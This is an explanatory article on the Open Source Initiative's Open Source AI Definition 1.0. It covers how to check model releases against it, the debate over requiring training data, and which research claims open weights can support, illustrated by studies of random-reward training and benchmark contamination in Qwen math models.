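# The Open Source AI Definition and whether open weights are enough for independent research

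## What the Open Source AI Definition requires and how to check a model against it

The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) states what a developer must provide for an AI system to count as open source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the Open Source Definition for software, published version 1.0 in October 2024. By then, companies were using the word "open" for very different things, and the European Union's AI Act had created exceptions for open source systems without settling which systems qualified. In its report on the drafting, the OSI says it had planned to finish in 2025 but brought the date forward because the groups it consulted feared that European regulators would write their own definition first.

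### What a release can contain

A language model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Developers write training code and run it on training data, mostly text, and the code gradually adjusts the weights until the model predicts the data well. Developers usually save copies of the weights during training, known as checkpoints. Anyone who has the final weights and the code to run them can use the model and adapt it by training it a little further. But the weights don't contain a readable list of the training data or a record of how the developers filtered it.

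A closed model stays on its owner's servers, and outsiders can use it only through an app or API. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whatever else the developer withholds. For a fully open model, the developer publishes the weights, training code and training data. "Open source" in the OSI's sense falls between the last two, because the definition requires more than the weights but not all the training data.

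### The four freedoms and the "preferred form"

The OSI started from the free software movement's view that anyone should be free to use a program for any purpose without asking permission, to study how it works, to modify it, and to share it with or without changes. Permission to modify a program is of little use without the materials for doing so. The second point of the OSI's software definition therefore requires a program to come with its source code, in the "preferred form in which a programmer would modify the program". For the Linux kernel, that form is clearly the source text. Programmers wrote it, edit it to change the kernel, and can reliably rebuild the working program from it.

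A trained model has no such text. A developer who wants to change its behavior might continue training from the existing weights, change the training code, or filter the data differently and retrain from scratch, and which of these is "preferred" depends on the change. According to the Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*, nobody had a clear answer when drafting began. The OSI eventually decided that training data is not the equivalent of source code, which critics still dispute.

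### The three requirements of version 1.0

Version 1.0 replaces the single item "source code" with three: data information, code and parameters. A release must include all of them.

Data information is a description of the training data, detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". It must cover all the data, including any that the developer cannot share, and give its provenance, scope and characteristics, how the developer obtained and selected it, and how it was labelled, processed and filtered. The developer must also provide two lists, one of all publicly available training data and one of all training data obtainable from third parties, including for a fee, and both must say where to get the data.

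The second requirement is the complete source code for training and running the system, including the code that processed and filtered the data, under an OSI-approved licence. The demand for training code is new, since the software definition never required programmers to publish their compilers. The Open Source Initiative's reason is that any standard compiler can build an ordinary program, but training code is not standardised, so others need the developer's own code to build a modified version on equal terms.

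Parameters are the weights and other configuration settings. The definition requires OSI-approved "terms" for parameters but "licenses" for code, because the law has not settled whether weights can be copyrighted. It mentions checkpoints from the middle of training only as an example of what the parameters "might include", so a developer can meet the parameters requirement with the final weights alone.

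Under the definition, weights count as "open source weights" only if they meet every requirement on the list. A release of weights under a permissive licence, without the code and the data information, should be called open-weight rather than open source.

### Four classes of data

The OSI's FAQ divides training data into four classes, based on what the law allows a developer to do with it, and sets a requirement for each class. The table shows these requirements alongside the wording of version 1.0 of the definition.

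| Class of data | Meaning | Duty in the FAQ | Duty in version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Anyone may copy, keep, modify and reshare it | Share it | Describe it, and list where to obtain it |
| Public | Anyone may inspect it for as long as it stays available | Disclose it, with details of where to obtain it | Describe it, and list where to obtain it |
| Obtainable | Others can get it, perhaps for a fee | Disclose it, with details of where to obtain it | Describe it, and list where to obtain it |
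| Unshareable | The developer cannot pass it on, as with personal information | Describe it in enough detail for a hospital, say, to build a dataset of identical structure from its own patients | Describe it |

The two documents differ on the first row. The Open Source Initiative writes in the FAQ that open data "must be shared", and it counts all legally shareable training data as part of the preferred form. The definition does not require this. It has no separate class for open data, which falls under "publicly available" data and only has to be listed. A developer who trained a model entirely on freely shareable text could therefore describe the text fully, list its sources, and still comply with version 1.0 without publishing a copy.

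A checker should apply the wording of the definition, since organisations have endorsed that text, and record separately whether the developer also met the stricter duty in the FAQ. The difference matters in practice because links disappear. The OSI warns in the FAQ that public data degrades in this way, and a listing of open datasets can too.

### Checking a release in three steps

The Open Source Initiative publishes a checklist of components but cautions that it is "not an operating manual". Volunteers derived it from the Model Openness Framework, a Linux Foundation project that grades releases in three classes, from "Open Model" up to "Open Science". Some observers prefer grades to a single pass-or-fail standard. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) says that the OSI's definition "did not gain support" and that measuring openness component by component is probably the better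 approach. The checklist can be used for either approach because the components are much the same.

The licence on the weights is the first thing to check, because it takes only a few minutes to read and a restrictive one means the model fails the definition. Apache 2.0 and MIT, two standard software licences approved by the OSI, pass. A company's own licence needs closer reading. Gabriel Toscano, a researcher at Duke University, collected several such licences in *open source ai discovery* (2025) and found that every one grants broad rights in the language of open source while restricting where or how people may use the model. Meta's licence for Llama 3 requires a company with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate licence, and an Alibaba licence for its Qwen models sets the threshold at 100 million for commercial use. Both clauses violate the freedom to use a system without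 asking permission. DeepSeek's model licence prohibits military use. Even if that restriction is reasonable, it conflicts with the freedom to use a system "for any purpose". xAI's terms for Grok 2 forbid training other general-purpose models on its outputs. A licence may still require modified versions to carry the same terms as the original.

The checklist also requires the code for data pre-processing, for training, validation and testing, and for running the model, as well as supporting libraries and tools and the model architecture, each under an OSI-approved licence. Most releases include a script for running the model, but that is only one of these items. Evaluation code is optional, and so is the model card, the summary page that accompanies most downloads. The pre-processing code deserves the most attention because version 1.0 relies on the code for the "full specification of how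 the data was processed and filtered". Without it, a checker has only the developer's description to go on.

The data description comes last because it takes the most judgment. If the developer has published the datasets themselves, the OSI advises that the requirement should be satisfied. Otherwise the checker must work out from a research paper, technical report or data card whether a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system. Neither the definition nor the checklist provides a measure of equivalence, a gap the OSI lists among the checklist's known limitations. The checker can instead look for each item in the definition, from provenance to filtering. A phrase like "a mixture of public web data" supplies none of them. The documents also need OSI-approved terms of their own, so a report that nobody may redistribute falls short even if it is complete.

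### Two current releases

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, put the weights of its flagship model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in early November 2026, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The model page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists 2.8 trillion parameters and a licence called "kimi-k3.1-pro". A licence named after the model is the company's own, and unless the OSI approves its terms, the release fails at the first step. Version 1.0 requires every element, so that failure alone would mean the model doesn't meet the definition, whatever Moonshot publishes about its training. The page also explains how to load the model with common libraries and serve it to users. These instructions help with the inference item but are not evidence about the training code, which a checker would have to look for separately, along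 with the data description. Moonshot's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* accurately calls the model "open-weight".

Olmicro is the fully open case. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released it on 30 November 2026. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* presents five base language models of 275 million to 2.7 billion parameters, with intermediate checkpoints, training code and evaluations. The largest has about a thousandth as many parameters as Kimi K3.1 Pro. Ai2 also released the training data, according to the announcement as quoted in らぼまる's article for a Japanese news site, *Olmicro 2.7B、モデルや学習データを公開 同サイズに匹敵しトークン減* (2026).

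Because its datasets are published, Olmicro meets the data requirement under the OSI's own guidance, and its data and checkpoints go beyond what version 1.0 requires. The training code satisfies the hardest part of the second step, but the licences still need checking. "Fully open" describes the parts that Ai2 released without specifying their licence terms, and らぼまる advises readers to look at the licence before any commercial use. A checker would read the licences on the weights, the code and the data, and Olmicro complies if all of them have OSI approval. An earlier OLMo model from Ai2 passed the OSI's own trial, which is encouraging but does not establish that a new release complies.

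### The trial of 2024

That trial took place between May and July 2024, while the definition was still in draft. Volunteers signed up to review 13 systems whose makers described them as open. The Open Source Initiative reports that most of the volunteers could not finish because they could not find public copies of the documents they needed.

Five models passed: Pythia from the research group EleutherAI, OLMo from Ai2, Amber and CrystalCoder from the LLM360 project, and Google's T5. BLOOM, StarCoder2 and Falcon would probably have passed if their makers had changed the legal terms. Llama 2 (Meta), Grok (xAI), Phi-2 (Microsoft) and Mixtral (Mistral) failed because they lacked required components or because of their legal terms.

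The OSI states in its FAQ that the results "are not certifications of any kind", although people sometimes cite the five as "OSI-compliant" models. The review record is also too weak to support that label. The reviewers worked from drafts 0.0.6 to 0.0.8, not from version 1.0. LLM360 reviewed its own models, three of Pythia's four reviewers came from EleutherAI, and T5 had a single reviewer. Three systems on the list of 13 (Arctic, OpenCV and Viking) have no published verdict, and StarCoder2 has a verdict but no named reviewer. The trial tested the draft at least as much as the models, because the OSI wanted to know whether a definition that did not require the training dataset would still admit Pythia, whose dataset faced a legal challenge in the United States, and still exclude Grok, Phi and Llama.

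Because of the unfinished reviews, the OSI decided to keep approving legal documents rather than individual systems, as it does for software. It reasons that only the developers are well placed to list a system's components and the terms on each, so certification would need their cooperation. This is fair, but the comparison with software is weaker than it looks. Someone who downloads a program's source code under an approved licence can see that the source is there, but an approved licence on a set of weights doesn't show whether the training code and data description exist. Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* argued for this reason that compliance checks must cover the systems themselves. The OSI acknowledges in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* that although half of the ten most-used open models in a 2026 survey have an OSI-approved licence,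 this "does not mean" that they meet the definition.

So anyone who wants to rely on the label has to do the checking. The OSI is still looking for ways to put the definition into practice. In *OSI brings the State of the Source to All Things Open 2026*, Vidal (2026) announced a meeting on the subject that the OSI planned to hold with Duke University in October 2026. By November, the OSI had begun the *Open Source AI Salons* (2026), a series of public discussions about the definition's future.

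### How releases fare now

Two surveys give some idea of how many releases would pass, though neither applies the full definition.

For a study of licences carried out with the OSI, Toscano searched Hugging Face for models with the word "open" in their name or metadata and found 20,069. The licence was "unknown" for 58 per cent of them and Apache 2.0 or MIT for 28 per cent. "Unknown" means that the platform's metadata recorded no licence, but terms may still exist elsewhere in the files. Most of the models are adaptations of larger ones, and a search for a word will also catch models whose makers never claimed to be open source. Toscano calls the findings preliminary and did not set out to rate any model's openness.

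In his second sample, of 2,028 models from prominent laboratories, only about 8 per cent have an unknown licence and about 61 per cent have Apache 2.0 or MIT, by the counts in his table. Small uploaders therefore account for most of the missing licences. The large laboratories usually attach a licence, but Toscano found that they generally release their flagship models under restrictive licences of their own and give standard licences to smaller or older models. None of the 70 Meta models in the sample has an OSI-approved licence listed. These figures date from 2025. Toscano, by then the OSI's Open Source AI Fellow, presented a newer survey in October 2026, which the OSI has posted as *ATO 2026* (2026).

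Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, examined 16 notable open releases in the September 2026 edition of *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none ships "the data recipe the OSI definition asks for". However, the footnote to this finding presents the ten points of the older definition for software as the OSI definition. Those points concern redistribution, source code and licence terms, and none mentions data. Of the two definitions, only the OSAID requires anything like a data recipe.

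Mozilla most likely meant the OSAID's data information and attached the wrong list. If so, all 16 releases fail, since a release without data information cannot comply whatever its licence. If Mozilla meant something stricter, such as the datasets themselves, some of the 16 might still pass on a good description. The finding covers prominent releases and does not extend to every developer. In the introduction to the same report, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing a national model with its weights, data and training code. Ten months before that edition, Ai2's *Olmo 3* had announced a flagship family with "full traceability back to training data".

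## Whether an open source AI definition should require the training data

Under version 1.0, a developer can withhold the training data and still call a system open source, as long as they describe the data in detail. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) calls this "the most contentious outcome" of the drafting. Critics object that nobody can fully study or rebuild a model without its data. The OSI answers that a stricter rule would confine open source AI to a tiny niche.

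### How the OSI arrived at the rule

The OSI began consulting people about open source and AI in 2022, and the discussion became stuck on data. Its board then set a deadline of October 2024 and two conditions. Developers, deployers, end users and people affected by AI decisions all had to support the definition, and the OSI had to be able to name existing systems that met it. The second condition made a strict data rule harder to adopt, because few systems could have met one.

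In February 2024 the OSI tried to get past the argument by asking volunteers about particular systems. Four workgroups, with 32 members in total, each reviewed one system. Three took the language models BLOOM, Llama 2 and Pythia, and the fourth took OpenCV, a computer vision library. Members received a list of components from a draft of the Model Openness Framework and voted on which ones people need in order to use, study, modify and share the system.

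The code for training and running the system was rated "required", as were the parameters, the architecture and the supporting libraries. Data pre-processing code was "likely required". Training datasets were only "maybe required", along with testing datasets, usage documentation and the research paper. The OSI made everything rated "required" or "likely required" compulsory in its next draft, version 0.0.6, in March 2024.

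The OSI says it drew that line "arbitrarily" so that it could test a draft that did not require the training dataset in that summer's trial. Pythia passed the trial and Llama 2 failed.

In its FAQ, the Open Source Initiative (OSI) describes the vote with more confidence, writing that the volunteers considered code more important than data for modifying a system and that the trial "validated" this result. But the trial showed only that the draft sorted the models much as the OSI had hoped. The reviewers looked for documents and licences and were not asked to modify a model without its data, so the trial could not show whether weights and code are enough to do so.

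### Whether weights are like a compiled program

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a file that a computer can run but people can hardly read or edit. Critics of the OSI's rule see the weights as the binary and the training data as part of the source.

Mo Zhou, a developer of the Linux-based operating system Debian, had been a member of the Llama 2 workgroup. In *Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2024), a message to other Debian developers, Zhou imagined a model that starts to deliver advertisements. If an ordinary open source program did this, anyone could delete the code responsible and recompile. Zhou argued that if a model's training data is hidden, only the original developer can diagnose the problem and produce a version without it. Zhou calls such models "ToxicCandy" when they come with an open source licence.

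Bradley Kühn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a non-profit that supports free software, objected on similar grounds. In *Open Source AI Definition Erodes the Meaning of "Open Source"*, Kühn (2024) complained that the definition does not ensure that the public can reproduce "the scientific process of building these systems".

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that training data is not source code, because nobody programs a model by writing its data. It accepts that the data matters for studying a model, but says that practitioners don't necessarily use it to modify one. It adds that the older definition for software never required exact reproducibility either, and that even a model's creators struggle to repeat a training run. The OSI argues that the code and the data information let other developers build their own version "using the same information as the original developers".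 A critic in the forum thread *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* objected to that phrase, pointing out that the original developers had the data itself, while everyone else gets a description of it.

The comparison with compiled programs is weakest on modification, because developers routinely change a model by training its existing weights further, while programmers rarely edit a binary. Kühn partly agrees. He regards freely licensed, public training data as the "ideal and preferred form" for modifying a model, but finds the relation between data and weights "philosophically much more complicated" than that between source and binary. He is not sure that requiring all the training data is the only acceptable rule, and he expects a good answer to take at least a decade. His main demand is that the OSI withdraw the definition and reissue it as "recommendations".

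### Two ways to remove a bias

Suppose a model that writes job references tends to call men ambitious and women helpful, even when the notes it receives are otherwise identical.

A researcher could write a few thousand balanced references and train the released model on them, which takes some training code but none of the original data. The OSI is right that people can modify a model this way, and Zhou goes too far in claiming that only the original developer can fix a bias. However, the researcher will not know where the bias came from, and can test only some prompts, so the bias might still appear with others.

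Another researcher might want to remove the cause of the bias by finding the passages in the original text that teach the association, deleting or rebalancing them, and training a new model from scratch. This requires the dataset. With only a description, the researcher would have to collect the listed sources again, although some pages will have changed or disappeared, and do without any data the developer could not share. The new model would then differ from the old one in many ways besides the intended one, so the researcher could not tell whether changing those passages had removed the bias.

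Most people cannot afford to retrain a large model, so many users lose little in practice when the dataset is missing. But searching a dataset costs far less than retraining on it, and the freedom to study a system includes searching its training data. The critics have the better case on this point, and the OSI partly concedes it by saying that the data is important for study.

### The legal argument and the hospital example

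The Open Source Initiative's legal argument is stronger. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) lists several situations in which a developer may train on data but not republish it. Patients may agree to let a medical model train on their records but not to have the records published. Exceptions in European copyright law allow training on protected works but not redistributing them. Copyright law also varies by country, so a dataset may be legal to share in one country but not in another. And a large dataset will almost always contain some protected material by accident, so a model could lose its open source status years after release if the definition required developers to share all the training data. An article on the conference site All Things Open adds that such a rule could push developers into violating copyright and would permanently limit open source systems to smaller datasets.

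The OSI's preferred example is a hospital that trains a model on its patients' scans and publishes the weights, the code and a detailed description of the scans. Another hospital cannot have the scans, but it can assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients, train on that, and share the result. The second hospital would still have to trust the first's account of who the patients were and how doctors labelled the images.

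If the definition required the full training data, the first hospital could still publish all of this. It would lose only the right to call the model open source and whatever benefits come with the name. So the example shows that a description of the data can be very useful when the data must stay private, but not that a model released with only a description should get the same label as one released with the full dataset.

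Open Future largely agrees with the Open Source Initiative (OSI) about the size of the niche. It wrote in 2024 that openly licensed material was too scarce and too uniform to train large models well, and that nearly all open developers relied on text scraped from the web. The niche has grown since then. In 2025 the OSI pointed to the Common Pile, an open dataset from EleutherAI, and to Ai2's OLMo project, which it described as training models entirely on open datasets.

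None of these legal arguments justifies withholding data that the developer is free to share, yet version 1.0 allows it. The OSI's own summary of 2025 is stricter than version 1.0. According to the summary, developers must provide the complete training data, or detailed information about it where "distribution isn't possible". If version 1.0 contained that condition, the critics would have much less to object to.

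### Proposed compromises

Some critics would accept training data that is not openly licensed. The forum post *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* proposes that the definition require the training datasets but, at least for a transitional period, accept any that the public can access freely. Its main example is Common Crawl, a free web archive whose operator does not own the copyright in the archived pages. A participant in *A Journey toward defining Open Source AI* suggested a similar test, under which the public must be able to get the data on the same terms as the model's builders did.

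Either rule would admit a model trained on public web text and exclude the hospital's, without requiring developers to redistribute anything. One participant who liked the idea warned that Debian still could not host such data, because free access does not include the right to distribute copies. Another replied that Japanese law has permitted training on such material since 2009. That helps developers training in Japan, but it does not give Debian the right to distribute copies.

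Another proposal is to use two labels, a higher one for models with open data and a lower one for models with only a description of their data. Open Future also thinks tiers would have been the easiest solution. Failing that, it would have kept "open source" for models with open data and given the OSI's standard another name. It accepts that training data isn't exactly equivalent to source code, but regards it as the closest thing a model has to a source.

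The Open Source Initiative rejects tiers because it sees open source as a "binary gate threshold". Linux and BSD, two families of operating systems, have different licences, but both are simply open source. This is a good reason to have a clear minimum, but each of two labels could have its own. With tiers, the hospital would have a recognised name for its model, and anyone who saw the higher label would know that the data was available. However, most developers might settle for the lower label.

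### Complaints about the process

Two of the eight members of the Llama 2 workgroup were Meta employees, and it was the only workgroup that could vote minus one against a component. A participant in the thread under *Proprietary Data Considered Harmful to Open Source AI* accused Meta's staff of using their role in the process to cancel out other people's votes and keep training data off the list of required components. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) calls the minus-one option an oversight. After forum members drew attention to it in September 2024, the OSI recounted without the minus-one votes and got the same results.

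The recount is a fair answer to the claim that those votes decided the outcome. It does not address the more basic complaint that the OSI itself chose where to draw the line between compulsory and optional components. The OSI also accepted everyone who volunteered for a role, sought out groups that such processes usually leave out, and estimates that 31 per cent of its volunteers were developers of open source AI, so the vote was not a survey of people who build models.

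Kühn complains that painters, novelists and musicians had no part in the drafting, although developers train models on their work. He also thinks the demand for existing examples favoured the companies that had moved first. The OSI has since acknowledged that the rapid pace sometimes hindered consensus, and recommends a longer timetable for future work.

### Supporters, and the case for asking less

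People who know the field well support the definition. EleutherAI wrote on the Open Source Initiative's endorsement page that the definition meets the needs of independent machine learning researchers. EleutherAI had an interest in the outcome, since a full-data rule would have put the open source status of its Pythia models at risk. Percy Liang, who directs a research centre on large models at Stanford, welcomed the requirement to publish the complete data-processing code, which he called "the primary driver of model quality". He added that "the devil is in the details" and that he would have more to say once people had tried to apply the definition. Arvind Narayanan of Princeton and Ayah Bdeir of Mozilla endorsed it without comment.

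Open Future considers the definition an important step because it sets a minimum for transparency about data. Open Future also notes that Meta, which calls its Llama models open source, publicly disagreed with the definition, and takes this as a sign that the definition puts pressure on companies.

Others think the definition already asks for too much. Cailean Osborne, an Oxford researcher in the Pythia workgroup, described the debate to the Open Source Initiative (OSI) as a tug-of-war between supporters of maximal transparency and supporters of "relatively light-touch requirements", which would basically admit open-weight models. Supporters of the lighter requirements think it should be enough to release the weights and fine-tuning code (the code for further training) under a free licence. The OSI's reply to Zhou supports their view, because if practitioners modify a model by starting from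 its weights, it is hard to see why a developer must also publish the original training code and describe the data.

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) argues that people should also be able to build their own version of a model from scratch. It adds that anyone who adapts a model needs to check it for bias, breaches of privacy or copyright, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data. These are good reasons to ask for more than the weights and a description of the training data, since nobody can find a poisoned document by reading a summary of the dataset.

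### Positions since 2025

FOSS Force, a news site, interviewed two early critics in September 2025 and found that neither had changed their mind. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition for software and co-founded the OSI, argued that users of an AI that remembers conversations become contributors to it, so a truly open system would have to make their conversations public. This is a problem for services that store or train on what users type, but not for a downloaded model, whose weights don't change with use. Perens also pointed out that open-washing had continued and that most AI companies did not accept the OSI's authority. Both points raise doubts about the definition's influence, but a stricter data rule would not obviously have made companies more willing to follow it.

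Amanda Brock, the head of OpenUK and a former OSI board member, said that the Open Source AI Definition had begun to undermine the older Open Source Definition. She would apply existing licences to software and data separately and write a new definition only for models, to fill the gap between them. OpenUK avoids the term "open source AI" wherever possible.

In his 2024 message, Zhou asked whether Debian's developers should vote, in a general resolution, on which AI models count as free software. He also mentioned that the Free Software Foundation, which originated the four freedoms, was working on its own criteria. Zhou had not followed up by January 2025, when a reply in the same thread, *Re: Concerns regarding the "Open Source AI Definition" 1.0-RC2* (2025), urged him to do so. The writer gave the example of the video player VLC, which had just demonstrated automatic subtitles produced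 by an embedded AI model, Whisper. VLC is open source by the older definition, but the writer argued that Whisper fails the new one, and that Debian would have to remove such models from popular programs or accept more files that nobody can rebuild.

Mozilla has moved towards grading openness. In *A New Approach to Open Source AI* (August 2026), Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, presents a framework that treats openness as "a gradient rather than a binary" and assesses data, code, weights and documentation separately. The framework grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. It is useful for describing a release, but because it deliberately sets no correct level of openness, it cannot be used to decide whether a developer who withholds the data may say "open source".

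The OSI has been discussing a revision since at least October 2025. A conference session that month, All Things Open's *12 Months After OSAID v.1* (2025), was due to give news of recommendations to the OSI's board on steps "toward an updated version". The OSI continued that work in autumn 2026 with salons scheduled for Raleigh on 21 October and Barcelona on 27 October. It asked participants to identify where they agree and disagree about the definition's future, under the Chatham House Rule, which lets them repeat what they heard but not who said it. Version 1.0 was still the current text on 10 November, when the OSI posted an article on the first salon.

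A possible wording for the data rule already exists in a shared vocabulary for AI openness, which the OSI contributed to and the G7 digital ministers approved on 29 May 2026. According to the forum post *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a system in the vocabulary's open source category may omit training data only where sharing is "legally or technically impossible", and the developer must then provide information about what is missing. If the OSI's definition included the same condition, developers would have to release whatever data they can lawfully share. The condition would make less difference to models trained on scraped web pages, because their developers could often say that copyright law prevents them from republishing the text.

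## When open weights are enough for a study and when they are not

Whether a release is open enough for research depends on the claim a researcher wants to make. Anyone can show that a chatbot once gave dangerous advice by typing in a question and saving the reply. Explaining why it did so may require the weights, the training data and checkpoints from several stages of training. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) sorts research claims by the access they need. The paper makes a methodological argument, with no experiments and no measurement of how often findings about closed models fail to replicate, so its conclusions depend on the strength of its reasoning.

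### Three problems with closed models

A study of a model is of little use to others unless they can test the same model later. Companies update their models, sometimes without announcing it, and eventually retire them. Michaelov and colleagues cite a 2024 article by Chen, Zaharia and Zou, which found that scores on a test of recognising prime numbers changed by up to 60 per cent between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Those versions of GPT-3.5 are no longer available, so nobody can repeat the test on them.

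A result may also come from something other than the model. A chat product can add hidden instructions to the user's question, search the web, filter the answer or use a calculator. A model does better at arithmetic with a calculator than without one. The product also chooses each word from the probabilities that the model computes, using a method that companies rarely disclose. So when a product's score changes, outsiders cannot tell whether the company changed the model or another part of the product.

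Finally, companies withhold information that many tests need. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, but most closed products return only text. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. To test whether a model's text fits the physical world, a researcher would compare the probability of "leaves", which is unlikely but possible, with that of "water", which is impossible. The product's top choice reveals neither probability. Asking the product which word makes more sense is a different test, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Researchers can't rely on asking it for the probabilities either, because the figures it writes may not match the ones it computes.

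### Matching a claim to a level of access

To use the table, a researcher writes the intended claim as a single sentence, finds the matching row and reads across. The verdicts on closed access and open weights come from Michaelov and colleagues. The last column draws on their discussion and their proposed checklist for authors and reviewers.

| Claim | Closed access | Open weights | What may still be missing |
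|---|---|---|---|
| Existence proof: a system did this at least once | Enough | Enough | Nothing |
| Checkable solution: a proof or program that others can verify | Enough | Enough | Nothing |
| Evaluation: the model behaves this way on these inputs | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed | Enough | Training data, if the claim is about a general ability |
| Comparison: one model does better than another | Only in principle, if the version stays fixed and the model can run apart from the product | Enough | Training data and design details for each model |
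| Behavioural interpretability: the outputs show why the model behaves this way | Only in principle, if all three problems are solved | Enough | Training data and design details, to rule out other explanations |
| Mechanistic interpretability: the internal workings produce the behavior in this way | Not enough | Sometimes enough | Training data, training code or checkpoints |

Small changes in a claim's wording can change the access needed to support it. "This product produced a correct proof on 3 December" needs only closed access. "This model solves 80 per cent of the problems in this test" needs a fixed version, which in practice means weights. "This model can reason about geometry" also needs some assurance that the problems were not in the model's training data.

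Researchers can reliably judge whether a checkable solution is correct, because a proof is valid or invalid whatever produced it. Claims about what the solution shows a system can do need more careful wording. A product that answers an old competition problem may have found the solution online or memorised it, so the answer shows that the system can produce the solution but not that it can work it out.

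The table overstates what researchers can evaluate with open weights alone. Michaelov and colleagues themselves warn that an unknown overlap between training and test data "can present a substantial confound", and they say in their checklist that claims about general abilities may require the training data. Someone who relied only on the table could run a test correctly on an open-weights model and still draw the wrong conclusion.

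### What weights make possible

With the weights, a researcher can keep a copy of the exact model, see the probability it assigns to any word, and read its internal states (the numbers it computes between input and output). They can also train the model further and see what changes. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that some alignment and interpretability research needs this direct access.

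One widely discussed interpretability study, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025), needed only the weights of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba model specialised in mathematics. The study used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the model answers a question several times, a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not, and training makes the rewarded answers more likely. This raised the model's score on MATH-500, a standard test of 500 problems, by 29.1 percentage points from 49.4 per cent. When coin tosses decided the rewards instead, the score still rose by 21.4 points.

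To find out why, Shao and colleagues read the model's answers. Before the extra training, 65 per cent contained Python code, although the model had no means of running it. Answers with code were right 60.9 per cent of the time, and those without it 28 per cent. (A table in the paper gives 35 per cent for those without code, but only 28 fits the overall score of 49.4.) Training with random rewards raised the share with code to about 95 per cent. They then tested whether the code mattered by making every answer start with "Let's solve this using Python." With no further training, the Qwen model's score rose to 64.4 per cent, while that of Llama3.1-8B-Instruct fell from 36.8 to 15.2.

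This is good evidence that random rewards work partly by strengthening a habit the model already has. It is not the whole explanation, because when the researchers rewarded particular wrong answers only if they contained no Python, the MATH-500 score rose as much as it did without that condition.

The training algorithm suggests how a coin toss could strengthen a habit. For each question, it compares an answer's reward r with the mean m and standard deviation s of the rewards for all the answers to that question:

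A = (r − m) / s

Training makes the answer more likely if A is positive and less likely if A is negative. With random rewards, A averages zero for both right and wrong answers, so the rewards contain no information about mathematics. But the algorithm also "clips" each update, which limits how far a word's probability can move. Suppose the limit is 20 per cent. A word with a probability of 0.5 reaches the upper limit at 0.6. For a word at 0.85, the limit would be 1.02, which is above the maximum possible probability of 1, so clipping doesn't limit its rise. Shao and colleagues argue that clipping therefore favours whatever the model already tends to write. When they switched it off, scores rose in some runs and fell in others, apparently by chance.

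Others could check these results because they had the same weights. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the gain on MATH-500 but found that the untrained Qwen model scored much better without the official chat template, the standard formatting around each question. Much of the apparent improvement came from the model adapting to the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu re-examined the starting scores in a group of reinforcement learning papers that included the one by Shao and colleagues. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) reports that they checked seven papers and found the starting scores "significantly underreported".

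### Whether Qwen had already seen the test

Researchers could not tell from the weights where Qwen's abilities came from. Wu and colleagues suspected that its training data, which Alibaba has not published, included the MATH-500 benchmark. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem, it reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6 per cent of cases and answered 53.6 per cent of the truncated problems correctly. The corresponding figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. Qwen completed none of the problems in LiveMathBench, a test released after the model. In the AIME competition, it completed 20 per cent of the 2024 problems and none of the 2025 problems, although each set has only 30.

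A model could hardly reproduce half of a test word for word without having seen it. This alone does not show that memorisation explains the gains from random rewards. Wu and colleagues repeated the training on newly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards steadily improved performance, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. They concluded that the earlier gains came mainly from contamination, the presence of test questions in the training data.

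That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the experiment, because the two experiments differed in more than whether Qwen had seen the questions. The new problems were long calculations with fractions, squares and cubes, unlike the written problems in MATH-500, and the correct rewards depended on how close an answer came to the correct one. Random rewards also produced small, unstable gains on the shorter calculations, which the researchers attribute to the model learning the answer format.

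Later results suggest that contamination is only part of the explanation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found similar gains in Llama models, although Llama3.1-8B had shown little sign of memorising MATH-500. They also calculated that the effect of clipping is too small to teach a model anything useful. In their account, stronger models benefit more because they give fewer wrong answers that random rewards could reinforce.

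In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) went further and removed the questions. They used random rewards to train an OLMo-2 checkpoint, from Ai2's fully open family, on strings of random tokens (words and word fragments) preceded by an instruction to solve the maths problem. The score on new, synthetic problems rose from 20.5 per cent to 68.5 in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23. The researchers saw the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Because the test problems were new and the training text was random, memorised test questions cannot explain the improvement.

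*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable rewards, treats the cause as an open question because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping and models. It adds that the studies agree on one point, that tests older than the model "can make any reward look useful".

With access to Alibaba's training data, researchers could have searched the text to see which of the 500 problems it contained, how many copies there were of each, and whether they came with worked solutions. They could also have tested a conjecture by Shao and colleagues that Qwen was trained on many mathematical solutions written in code. However, a search for exact text would miss paraphrases and translations.

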